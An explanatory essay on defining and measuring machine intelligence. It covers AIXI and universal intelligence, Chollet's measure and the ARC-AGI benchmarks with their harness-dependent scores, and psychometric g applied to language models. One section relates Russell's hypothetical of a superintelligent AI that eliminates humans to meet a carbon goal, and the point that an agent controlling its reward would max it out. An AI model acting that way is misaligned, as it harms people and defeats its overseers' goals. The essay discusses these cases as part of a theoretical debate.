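Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score on this measure. Because the score is a weighted sum, maximising it is the same as maximising expected reward in an environment chosen at random, with simple ones more likely, when the agent doesn't know which was chosen. AIXI keeps track of every environment that fits its experience, weighted as in Solomonoff induction. It works out the expected total reward of each possible course of action, taking into account everything it might learn on the way, and takes the best next step. It will give up some reward to explore, but only if it expects the information to bring at least as much reward later.

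No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the complexities it uses for its weights. Even if someone supplied the weights, planning would be infeasible, because ten possible actions and ten possible responses on each turn give $10^{40}$ possible histories of 20 turns.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that programs can still come as close to the top score as we like if agents discount later rewards. Distant rewards then add very little, so a program can do nearly as well as AIXI by following a table of AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period and then doing anything at all. The table exists, although nobody has a procedure for filling it in.

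Some people will find it absurd to call a lookup table intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar objection to Turing's test, imagining a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Legg and Hutter accept that a table could count as intelligent, saying they care only whether a system succeeds in a wide range of environments.

AIXI also cannot model a world that contains itself or another agent like it, because its hypotheses cover only computable environments and an environment containing AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the framework to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other agents like themselves.

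### How the reference machine can change the ranking

The complexities in the worked example depend on the reference machine. On another machine, X might have complexity 5 and Y complexity 3. A would then score 0.050 and B 0.138, reversing their order. Neither agent does better in both X and Y, so their ranking depends on the weights.

Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors to Solomonoff's method of prediction. A predictor finds out what came next whatever it predicted, so enough data will correct a bad starting point. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial beliefs keep it from trying something, it may never find out that they were wrong.

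Leike and Hutter use this to construct machines on which AIXI behaves as badly as they like. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose any policy that a computer can carry out, for example "do nothing".
2. Let $\xi$ be AIXI's ordinary weighted mixture of environments. Define a new environment, $\nu$, that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows the chosen policy, and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it.
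3. Build a new mixture in which $\nu$ has 100 times the weight of $\xi$. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the mixture is legitimate.
4. While the agent follows the policy, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions. No observation can favour one over the other, so the agent goes on giving $\nu$ a probability of about 99%.
5. If the agent leaves the policy, it expects at most 1 × 1/101, or just under 0.01. It therefore stays with the policy as long as staying promises more than 0.01.

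Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. An AIXI with such a prior can follow a terrible policy indefinitely, and its score on the ordinary measure can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it might stick to a policy that gets one bit in three right, when random guessing would get about half.

Rigging the measure instead of the agent can also make AIXI score badly. Suppose 99% of the weight goes to an environment where the ordinary AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. For every policy that a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which that policy scores close to the maximum.

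They also prove that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. Wherever two policies first act differently, some environment rewards one of them forever and gives the other nothing, and another environment does the opposite. So if we include every environment, dominance cannot rank any two policies, and the ranking depends entirely on the weights.

### Natural machines, relative scores and exploration

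These machines could be excluded as contrived by requiring a natural one. Hibbard (2008) had already argued that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is constrained, and supported this with a no-free-lunch theorem for a finite version of the measure. But "natural" is hard to define, as it is for Solomonoff induction. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a unique weighting of machines from how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable weighting exists.

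It doesn't help much to require that the chosen machine and a standard one can each imitate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The requirement can also still admit a rigged machine. In the dogmatic construction with a threshold of 0.01, the rigged machine needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the standard one. The standard machine can imitate the rigged one with a program that, apart from a fixed number of extra bits, is short whenever the chosen policy is simple. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that any class of machines with desirable properties for induction must not allow arbitrary weights. This narrows the search for a natural machine but doesn't complete it.

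Researchers could also agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests treating one as a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Researchers could still write programs in their preferred language by counting its interpreter as part of their background information. This would make results comparable, as agreeing on the metre did for lengths. However, changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas switching from metres to feet does not change which of two tables is longer.

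Leike and Hutter themselves conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and more recent work by Hutter and Legg is fairly close to this. Genewein and colleagues use the score to formally ground the idea of a continuum that runs from human-level AI, through systems that outperform large organisations, to AIXI, but say they don't use the score literally. They acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. They also consider restricting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, though doing so strictly would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

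This seems sensible to me as engineering, but it gives up much of what proponents of the single-quantity view wanted. Weighting by program length was meant to avoid subjective judgements, and now someone has to decide which sources are interesting and which tasks people care about.

A different remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds exploration to a design like AIXI's. Its average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. The standard is also lenient, because an agent that falls into a pit with no way out counts as optimal if nothing it could do in the pit would earn more. Exploration can free an agent from its initial beliefs, but the intelligence measure still needs weights, so its ranking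 of agents still depends on the reference machine.

### Attempts at a practical test

José Hernández-Orallo built a usable test on related ideas, the C-test, in 1998, before Legg and Hutter published their definition. It consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, each with a calculated complexity. The sequence *a, d, g, j* continues with *m* and has complexity 9. The sequence *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* continues with *g* and has complexity 12, because it interleaves two patterns. To make complexity computable, he counted a program's running time as well as its length. Legg and Hutter thought people's results looked reasonable, but objected that continuing a sequence never requires a person to act on anything.

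Legg and Veness estimated the full measure by sampling. They generated programs at random, bit by bit, and ran each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so a plain average of an agent's results already gives them more weight. The programs were written in a tiny language with eight symbols, plus an instruction for producing random symbols, and any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn was stopped. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. The scores ranked several learning algorithms roughly as expected from their designs.

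That result shows that a workable test is possible, at least for a few algorithms and one simple language, but its scores still depend on the choice of machine. Legg and Veness explain that a machine resembling the language Lisp would favour agents good with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour agents good with logical rules. They thought a more complex machine, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, would match real problems better but be much harder to build.

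In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an intelligence test for any system, including animals and extraterrestrials. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, gave a prototype to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The player moves between a few cells, looking for rewards. Insa Cabrera wanted to see whether the gap between their scores would match the real difference in their intelligence.

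*Comparing Humans and AI Agents*, a conference paper from the same year by Insa Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others, reported that people and Q-learning got similar scores in small, randomly generated worlds. Nobody took this to show that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. A more likely explanation is that such worlds leave out most of what people are good at, such as using language and dealing with other people. Insa Cabrera proposed adding social behaviour and adjusting the complexity of the environments. These changes may well be improvements, but they rest on a prior judgement about what intelligence includes, and the formula was meant to replace that kind of judgement.

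Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure, scored over a whole lifetime of learning. A trained model has already seen its training data, so it should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

### Whether intelligence includes choosing sensible goals

All these measures take the goal as given. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks this leaves out part of intelligence. In 2019 she and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, disagreed about it in the *New York Times*. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to bring carbon dioxide back to pre-industrial levels and decides to get rid of the human population. Mitchell replied that a machine without the common sense to see what was wrong with this plan would not be superintelligent. She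 argued that people's intelligence is closely tied to their goals, values and common sense, and that it isn't clear they can be separated.

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that a machine's competence does not determine its goals. A machine may understand exactly what people meant and still pursue something else, because understanding a wish is different from being built to fulfil it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a similar claim the orthogonality thesis.

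For idealised agents, the mathematics supports Russell, because nothing in the definition of competence favours sensible goals over absurd ones. Leike and Hutter observe that reversing the rewards turns the best possible agent into the worst, so getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's reward with a utility function over entire histories, and proves that an optimal policy exists for any such function that is continuous in a suitable sense.

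There is also a practical reason to set the goal from outside the agent. An agent that could choose its own goal could choose one it had already achieved. Legg and Hutter make the same point about reward, arguing that if an agent completely controlled its reward, the perfect agent would always give itself the maximum, and the measure would be meaningless.

Still, the idealised agents don't settle Mitchell's claim about the systems people build. AIXI has unlimited computing power and is given its goal, whereas a trained system gets both its abilities and its aims from training, which might link them. Whether it does is an empirical question. Mitchell is also right about intermediate goals. The parent with the broken-down car has to realise that it is time to call a repair shop, and a system that chooses such steps badly will score poorly on any of these measures.

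So the disagreement is about final goals. If a system had to have sensible final goals to count as intelligent, someone would have to specify which goals are sensible, and people with different values would rank the same systems differently. Russell's usage avoids this by treating the wisdom of a goal as a separate question. It also allows a system to have the highest possible intelligence and use it for something nobody wants.

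## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Two programs can play chess equally well although one learned from a thousand games and the other from a hundred million. A score for achieving goals, such as Legg and Hutter's, mostly hides this difference once both programs have finished learning. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers should measure it. A developer can achieve almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough training data or writing enough of the solution into the program, so that skill is weak evidence of how the system would cope with a task nobody prepared it for.

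In people, skill is usually good evidence of intelligence. Someone who becomes good at chess had limited time to learn it and started with much the same innate equipment as everyone else, so she probably learns other things well too. None of this holds for a chess program. Chollet therefore treats intelligence as the process that produces skill. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that neither it nor its developer foresaw. He includes the developer because a developer who foresees a task can build in the answer. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that this efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

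### Chollet's formula

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's measure of a system's intelligence is

$$I = \underset{T \,\in\, \text{scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right].$$

The *scope* is the set of tasks $T$ that the evaluator cares about. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill the system has to reach, and $\omega_T$ is a weight for how much that skill is worth. A curriculum $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. The fraction measures efficiency. Its three terms all refer to the solution, which is the shortest program that performs the task at the required level.

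- **Priors** ($P$) are the share of the solution that the system already had before training. If the solution is 1,000 bits long, and someone with a copy of the untrained system would need only 800 more bits to write it down, $P$ is 0.2.
- **Experience** ($E$) is the share that the training data supplied. It includes only information that bears on the solution and that the system still lacked. Repeating a lesson therefore adds nothing for a system that absorbed it the first time, but it counts again for one that didn't.
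- **Generalisation difficulty** ($G$) is the share still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If that program also solves the real task, $G$ is zero. If the real task differs a lot from the training, $G$ is close to 1.

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, learn a card game to the same standard, and the solution is 1,000 bits long. A and B both start with 200 bits of it, because they can count and compare cards. A then watches ten games, and B watches ten thousand. C watches the same ten games as A, but its developer has already written 700 bits of the solution into it.

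| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.33 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

All three play equally well, but A scores more than nine times as high as the others. The extra games lower B's score in two ways, by increasing its experience and by leaving it less to work out. C's built-in knowledge has the same effect. If C's developer had built in the whole solution, both the difficulty and the score would be zero.

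Nobody could compute real figures for this table, because priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed. The evaluator also has to choose a reference machine, a scope, the skill levels and the weights. Chollet accepts this, because he thinks intelligence makes sense only relative to a scope, and he chooses a human one. His formula produces a single number, but changing the scope could change how the same systems rank. The formula also leaves out computing time and energy, which he treats as separate kinds of efficiency.

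### From the formula to the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's practical substitute was a test that keeps priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone, then counts successes. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows pairs of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the grids are up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten colours, and a task typically has two to six example pairs. The transformation might move objects as if gravity were pulling on them, or remove everything except the largest structure.

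The rule changes with every task, so a solver gets only a handful of relevant examples. To limit the prior knowledge needed, Chollet avoided language and facts about the world. The tasks rely on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist and that agents have goals, as well as a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry.

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same grid format but has harder rules. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, launched it in March 2025, after at least two people had solved each task within two attempts.

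ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with games. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for evaluations that the organisers run, and 55 private ones for a competition. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can take certain actions, but gets no rules or stated goal. It has to act to find out what the objects do and what completes a level. Later levels combine these discoveries in harder ways.

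The games make it possible to measure experience directly, by counting actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, calls it an "opinionated decision" to use this one count to stand for data, time, computing and risk. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI system that takes 20 scores $(10/20)^2$, or 25%. One that takes 100 scores 1%, so trying everything at random scores very little. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing. Thinking does not lower the score, because only actions in the game are counted.

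The human baseline changed during 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, and that beating it earned no bonus. By September, ARC Prize was using the median player among those who completed the level. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on another system for playing the games, describes a bonus that can raise a level's score to 115%. The median is easier to match than the second-best player, so scores under the two rules aren't directly comparable.

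The average person also scores below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The claim that "humans can solve every game" means that some people solved each one.

### How fast the scores rose

Scores on version 1 stayed low for years. The winner of the 2020 competition scored 20%, and the best score was still around 34% in early 2024, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper *ARC-AGI-2*. Meanwhile, developers had scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000. This fitted Chollet's argument well, since far more data and computing had greatly improved the models' skill at other tasks but had helped little with this one.

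Systems that adapt to each task or reason at length before answering then improved. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the best competition entry of 2024 reached 55.5% and that OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75% that December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% in June 2026.

Scores on version 2 rose faster. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), gives a best score of 24% in that year's competition, at $0.20 a task. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. The competition sets tighter limits on computing, but Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed its 85% target in the results of 4 December, and the winner scored 91.25%.

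The best verified score on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch in March 2026, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 to 30.2% later that month. At the start of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

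### One model, two scores

That software, called a *harness*, controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and brief notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

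OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but Chollet accepted much of its argument. He rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He allows general settings that were not developed for the test and are available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

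ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

The choice of harness affected Astra's scores more than its reasoning effort did. Across six effort settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on Standard and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Adapter. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than on Standard at maximum effort. The article also corrects the comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was widely repeated,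 including by TNW. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

Later models show similar gaps. Faisal gives the Standard scores below for the three models after Astra.

| Model | ARC Prize's date, 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
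| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize does not say which harness produced Fable's 97.7%, but it was presumably the Adapter, since the Standard score is lower. If so, the models' ranking depends on the harness, with Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Standard and behind it on the Adapter.

Chollet's formula suggests that whether a test measures the model or the model plus its harness depends on how much of the solution the harness supplies. A harness with hand-written strategies for a game supplies a lot, and those strategies count as priors. In one test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

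Preserving a model's own reasoning is different, because it gives the model almost no extra information about the games. A person who forgot her reasons after every move would do badly too, and ARC Prize tested people with their memories intact. The Adapter score therefore looks like the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it provides all the information needed to solve each game and gives every model the same interface. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage by deciding for itself what to write down. But the same interface puts some models at a greater disadvantage if their developers trained them to rely on retained reasoning.

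Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, is a harder case. It has a model write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. With Schema and no change to the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games. The team reported these results itself, and it reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better score. Schema contains no solution to any particular game, but its designers knew what kind of game to expect. Nobody can compute how much of that knowledge counts as a prior.

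### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. In the Adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes people who failed to complete a level, so the comparison is with the typical successful player.

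This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. It now thinks that once a leading model has learned the mechanics, it generally acts about as efficiently as a person.

Astra learned from less experience of the games than people did, which is the efficiency Chollet's definition measures, but it cost far more. The Adapter run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The foundation estimates that the energy a brain uses on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Costs also vary widely among AI systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

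ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules, no randomness and definite goals, and the foundation says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. It does call the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. That is consistent with Chollet's view, reported in April in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

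In 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation held that AGI would have arrived when its testers could no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. On that criterion, passing any one test can't be enough, though a critic could complain that the foundation writes another test each time a system passes. The criterion's weakness is that a failure to find such tasks might only show that the testers had run out of ideas.

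### Pre-training, human scope and practice

Before a language model attempts its first ARC puzzle, it has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The tests don't count this *pre-training*. ARC-AGI-3, for example, counts only the actions a model takes after the game begins.

Chollet's definition partly answers this. It counts information as prior knowledge or experience only if it shortens the solution, and an encyclopaedia should give little help with a truly new puzzle. The results on version 1 support this, since for years enormous increases in pre-training brought small gains. People also have innate knowledge and years of practice at handling objects. But neither point shows that people and models receive equal amounts of uncounted help, and a model trained on thousands of puzzle games may have had a great deal.

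Some small systems do well with little or no pre-training. ARC Prize gave an award in 2025 to CompressARC, which trains on each puzzle separately and uses no outside data. It solved about 20–34% of ARC-AGI version 1 tasks, roughly what the best systems managed in early 2024, although the figures may come from different sets of tasks. On Chollet's definition, reaching similar skill with so much less data makes CompressARC more efficient at these puzzles, as long as its designer did not build in much of the solution. Nobody would call it more intelligent in general than a leading language model. The definition allows for this, because a wider scope would include tasks such as holding a conversation, but the ARC-AGI tests don't include such tasks.

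*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test built tightly around one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. For example, Cognizant trained its small model from scratch on ARC data and designed it around the grids. The model solved about 76% of the public version 1 tasks but only about 17% on version 2, which has the same format.

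How a test presents its tasks also affects the result. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five ARC-AGI-3 games to text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The same family of models had scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. The text games only approximate the originals, whose logic is partly spatial, and clearing a level is an easier standard than matching human efficiency. Even so, part of what looked like an inability to learn new rules may have been trouble with visual grids. People find the grids easy partly because they have good eyesight and long practice with spatial tasks, which is what critics mean when they object that the scope is human.

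Chollet concedes that the scope is human and defends it. He thinks a comparison is fair only between systems with similar priors, and that people are the obvious reference point for anyone who wants human-like general intelligence. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means ARC-AGI can't rank a person against an octopus.

Developers can also train for the format once it is public. Their models then face tasks of a kind that somebody foresaw, which Chollet's definition tries to exclude. Claude Opus 5 was the first big success on version 3, and Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that result with one on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move,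 but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, because practice on similar games could improve reasoning about them.

ARC Prize defends its benchmark mainly by keeping the test tasks private and replacing each version as systems master it. Keeping the tasks private stops developers from training on the answers, but not on similar puzzles. Replacing the format works better, but only until developers have had time to study the new one.

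Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones. This will make the human baseline harder to set. Ordinary people could solve the earlier puzzles after a few examples or some exploration, but they rarely produce a new idea on demand. Counting actions is also not enough to judge whether an idea is new.

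## Intelligence as what test scores have in common

Chollet's argument relied on the fact that a person who becomes good at chess will probably learn other things well too. Psychologists have measured this tendency for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and even to be better at telling musical notes apart. When psychologists give a varied set of mental tests to a large group of people, nearly all the scores correlate positively, a finding they call the *positive manifold*. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

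Spearman thought that a single general intelligence, or *g*, explained these correlations. If he was right, researchers would not have to decide how much weight to give vocabulary relative to arithmetic, because they could calculate the weights from the correlations between the tests.

### Spearman's model

The model expresses a person's score on test $i$ as

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i.$$

Here $g$ is the person's general intelligence. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on $g$, and it is the same for everyone. The remainder $e_i$ covers whatever is specific to that test, including luck. Scores and $g$ are on scales with mean 0 and variance 1, and the remainders don't correlate with $g$ or with each other. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings:

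$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j.$$

Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a test of rotating shapes in the mind 0.6. The model predicts a correlation of 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 between vocabulary and rotation, and 0.42 between arithmetic and rotation. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that $g$ accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for rotation, or about half overall. In human data, $g$ typically accounts for 40 to 50%.

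Three tests are too few to check the model, because three loadings can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations. A fourth test with a loading of 0.5 should correlate at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the other three. Four loadings then have to reproduce six correlations, which is possible only if multiplying the correlation between any two tests by the correlation between the other two always gives the same product. Here, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 all equal 0.168.

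Real data often don't fit this pattern, because tests with similar content correlate more than their loadings predict. Many psychologists therefore place broader abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, between $g$ and the individual tests. The current version of this hierarchy, which some researchers have used to define AGI, has about 16 of these broader abilities. Other psychologists, such as Howard Gardner in his theory of multiple intelligences, reject a single general factor.

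### The case for *g*

The best evidence for *g* is how little it depends on the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a comparison in which the general factors of independently constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. Someone who ranks high on one set will therefore almost certainly rank high on another, and disputes about weighting hardly affect the ranking, at least among people. Beyond test scores, *g* also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

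Researchers have found a general factor in other animals too, including mice, dogs, orangutans and deer. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed this work in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). They thought that recent studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor measured it.

A general factor in mice can't come from schooling or practice at exams, so the animal evidence removes two obvious explanations of the general factor in humans. Temperament is harder to exclude, because a bold mouse will explore every maze and a frightened one may freeze in all of them. These studies compare animals mainly with others of their own species, so finding a general factor in mice and another in dogs doesn't put the two species on the same scale.

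### Three ways to get the correlations without *g*

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that the correlations could come from overlap between tests. On his account, the mind has a large number of small, independent elements, and each test uses a random sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements. People differ in how strong each one is, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. If vocabulary uses 640 elements and arithmetic uses 490, they will share about 314, because 64% of the 490 will also be among the 640. The correlation between them is

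$$\frac{314}{\sqrt{640 \times 490}} \approx 0.56.$$

If the rotation test uses 360 elements, its correlations with the other two are 0.48 and 0.42. Spearman's model gave the same figures, but here no element is more general than any other, and a test's loading reflects only how many elements it uses.

The agreement between different sets of tests doesn't rule this out. Suppose 20 tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, and a psychologist splits them into two sets of ten. People's totals on the two sets will correlate at 0.91, whatever produced the original correlations.

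Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006. Abilities might start out unrelated and then help one another grow. A child who reads a lot picks up more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own limit, $K$, plus a boost from the other:

$$x_1 = K_1 + m\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m\,x_1.$$

If the two limits are unrelated and equally variable, the abilities still correlate, at $2m/(1+m^2)$. With $m = 0.3$ the correlation is 0.55, higher than the average between human tests. This theory, *mutualism*, also predicts that the correlations are weak in very young children and strengthen as the children develop.

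Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *process overlap theory*, from 2016, is closer to Thomson's, but the overlap between tests isn't random. Many tests need the same few executive processes, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, along with skills specific to the test. The executive processes act as bottlenecks. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of keeping track of a rotation problem and, if she does, a 90% chance of solving it. She will succeed 54% of the time, and perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 60%.

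Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that correlations between tests are highest in groups with low IQs. The theory can explain this finding, because the same bottleneck would limit people in those groups on many tests. Spearman's simple model, with one set of loadings for everybody, doesn't predict it.

### A summary or a cause

These theories are all compatible with *g* being a good summary of people's test scores, but not with a single capacity producing those scores. On these theories, *g* is like a price index, which rises when bread and rent become more expensive but doesn't cause either increase. If *g* were a cause, it would be like the temperature of a room, which changes the reading on every thermometer in it.

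We can distinguish the two by intervening, but not by fitting Spearman's equation. Heating the room raises the reading on every thermometer, while subsidising bread lowers the price index without changing rents. If *g* is a single capacity, anything that increases it should raise every test score, especially those with the highest loadings. On Thomson's account, strengthening the elements used in arithmetic should help with other tests only to the extent that they use the same elements. Mutualism predicts something in between, because improving one of a child's abilities would gradually help the others.

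Factor analysis also describes only differences between the people or systems in a sample. If everyone had the same amount of some essential capacity, it would not contribute to the correlations, and the analysis would miss it. The loadings also depend on the sample, so a weighting that works well for ranking people is not necessarily right for ranking people against machines.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a similar distinction for AI systems, between the claim that a system does well on a broad range of tasks and the claim that it has a hidden trait that explains this. They argue that evaluators need only the first claim, and define a system's generality as its average performance over a distribution of tasks. This avoids a doubtful assumption about hidden traits, but someone still has to choose the distribution, so the weighting problem remains.

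### Factor studies of language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face. Many were near-copies of one another, which would have inflated the correlations, so they reduced the sample to 591. They used 12 tests, including school mathematics, medical knowledge and reading comprehension. All the correlations were positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

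Both figures are higher than for people, but a model with only a general factor did not fit well. The planned model, with four broad abilities under the general factor, could not be interpreted because it gave negative values for two variances, and a variance cannot be negative. The model that fit had a general factor, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. The second factor and the links were added after the data had been analysed.

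The tests may explain part of the higher correlations. Many of the benchmarks contain hundreds of questions, so luck affects the scores less than it does on a short human test. None of the benchmarks tests spatial ability, either. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skills the models acquired in training.

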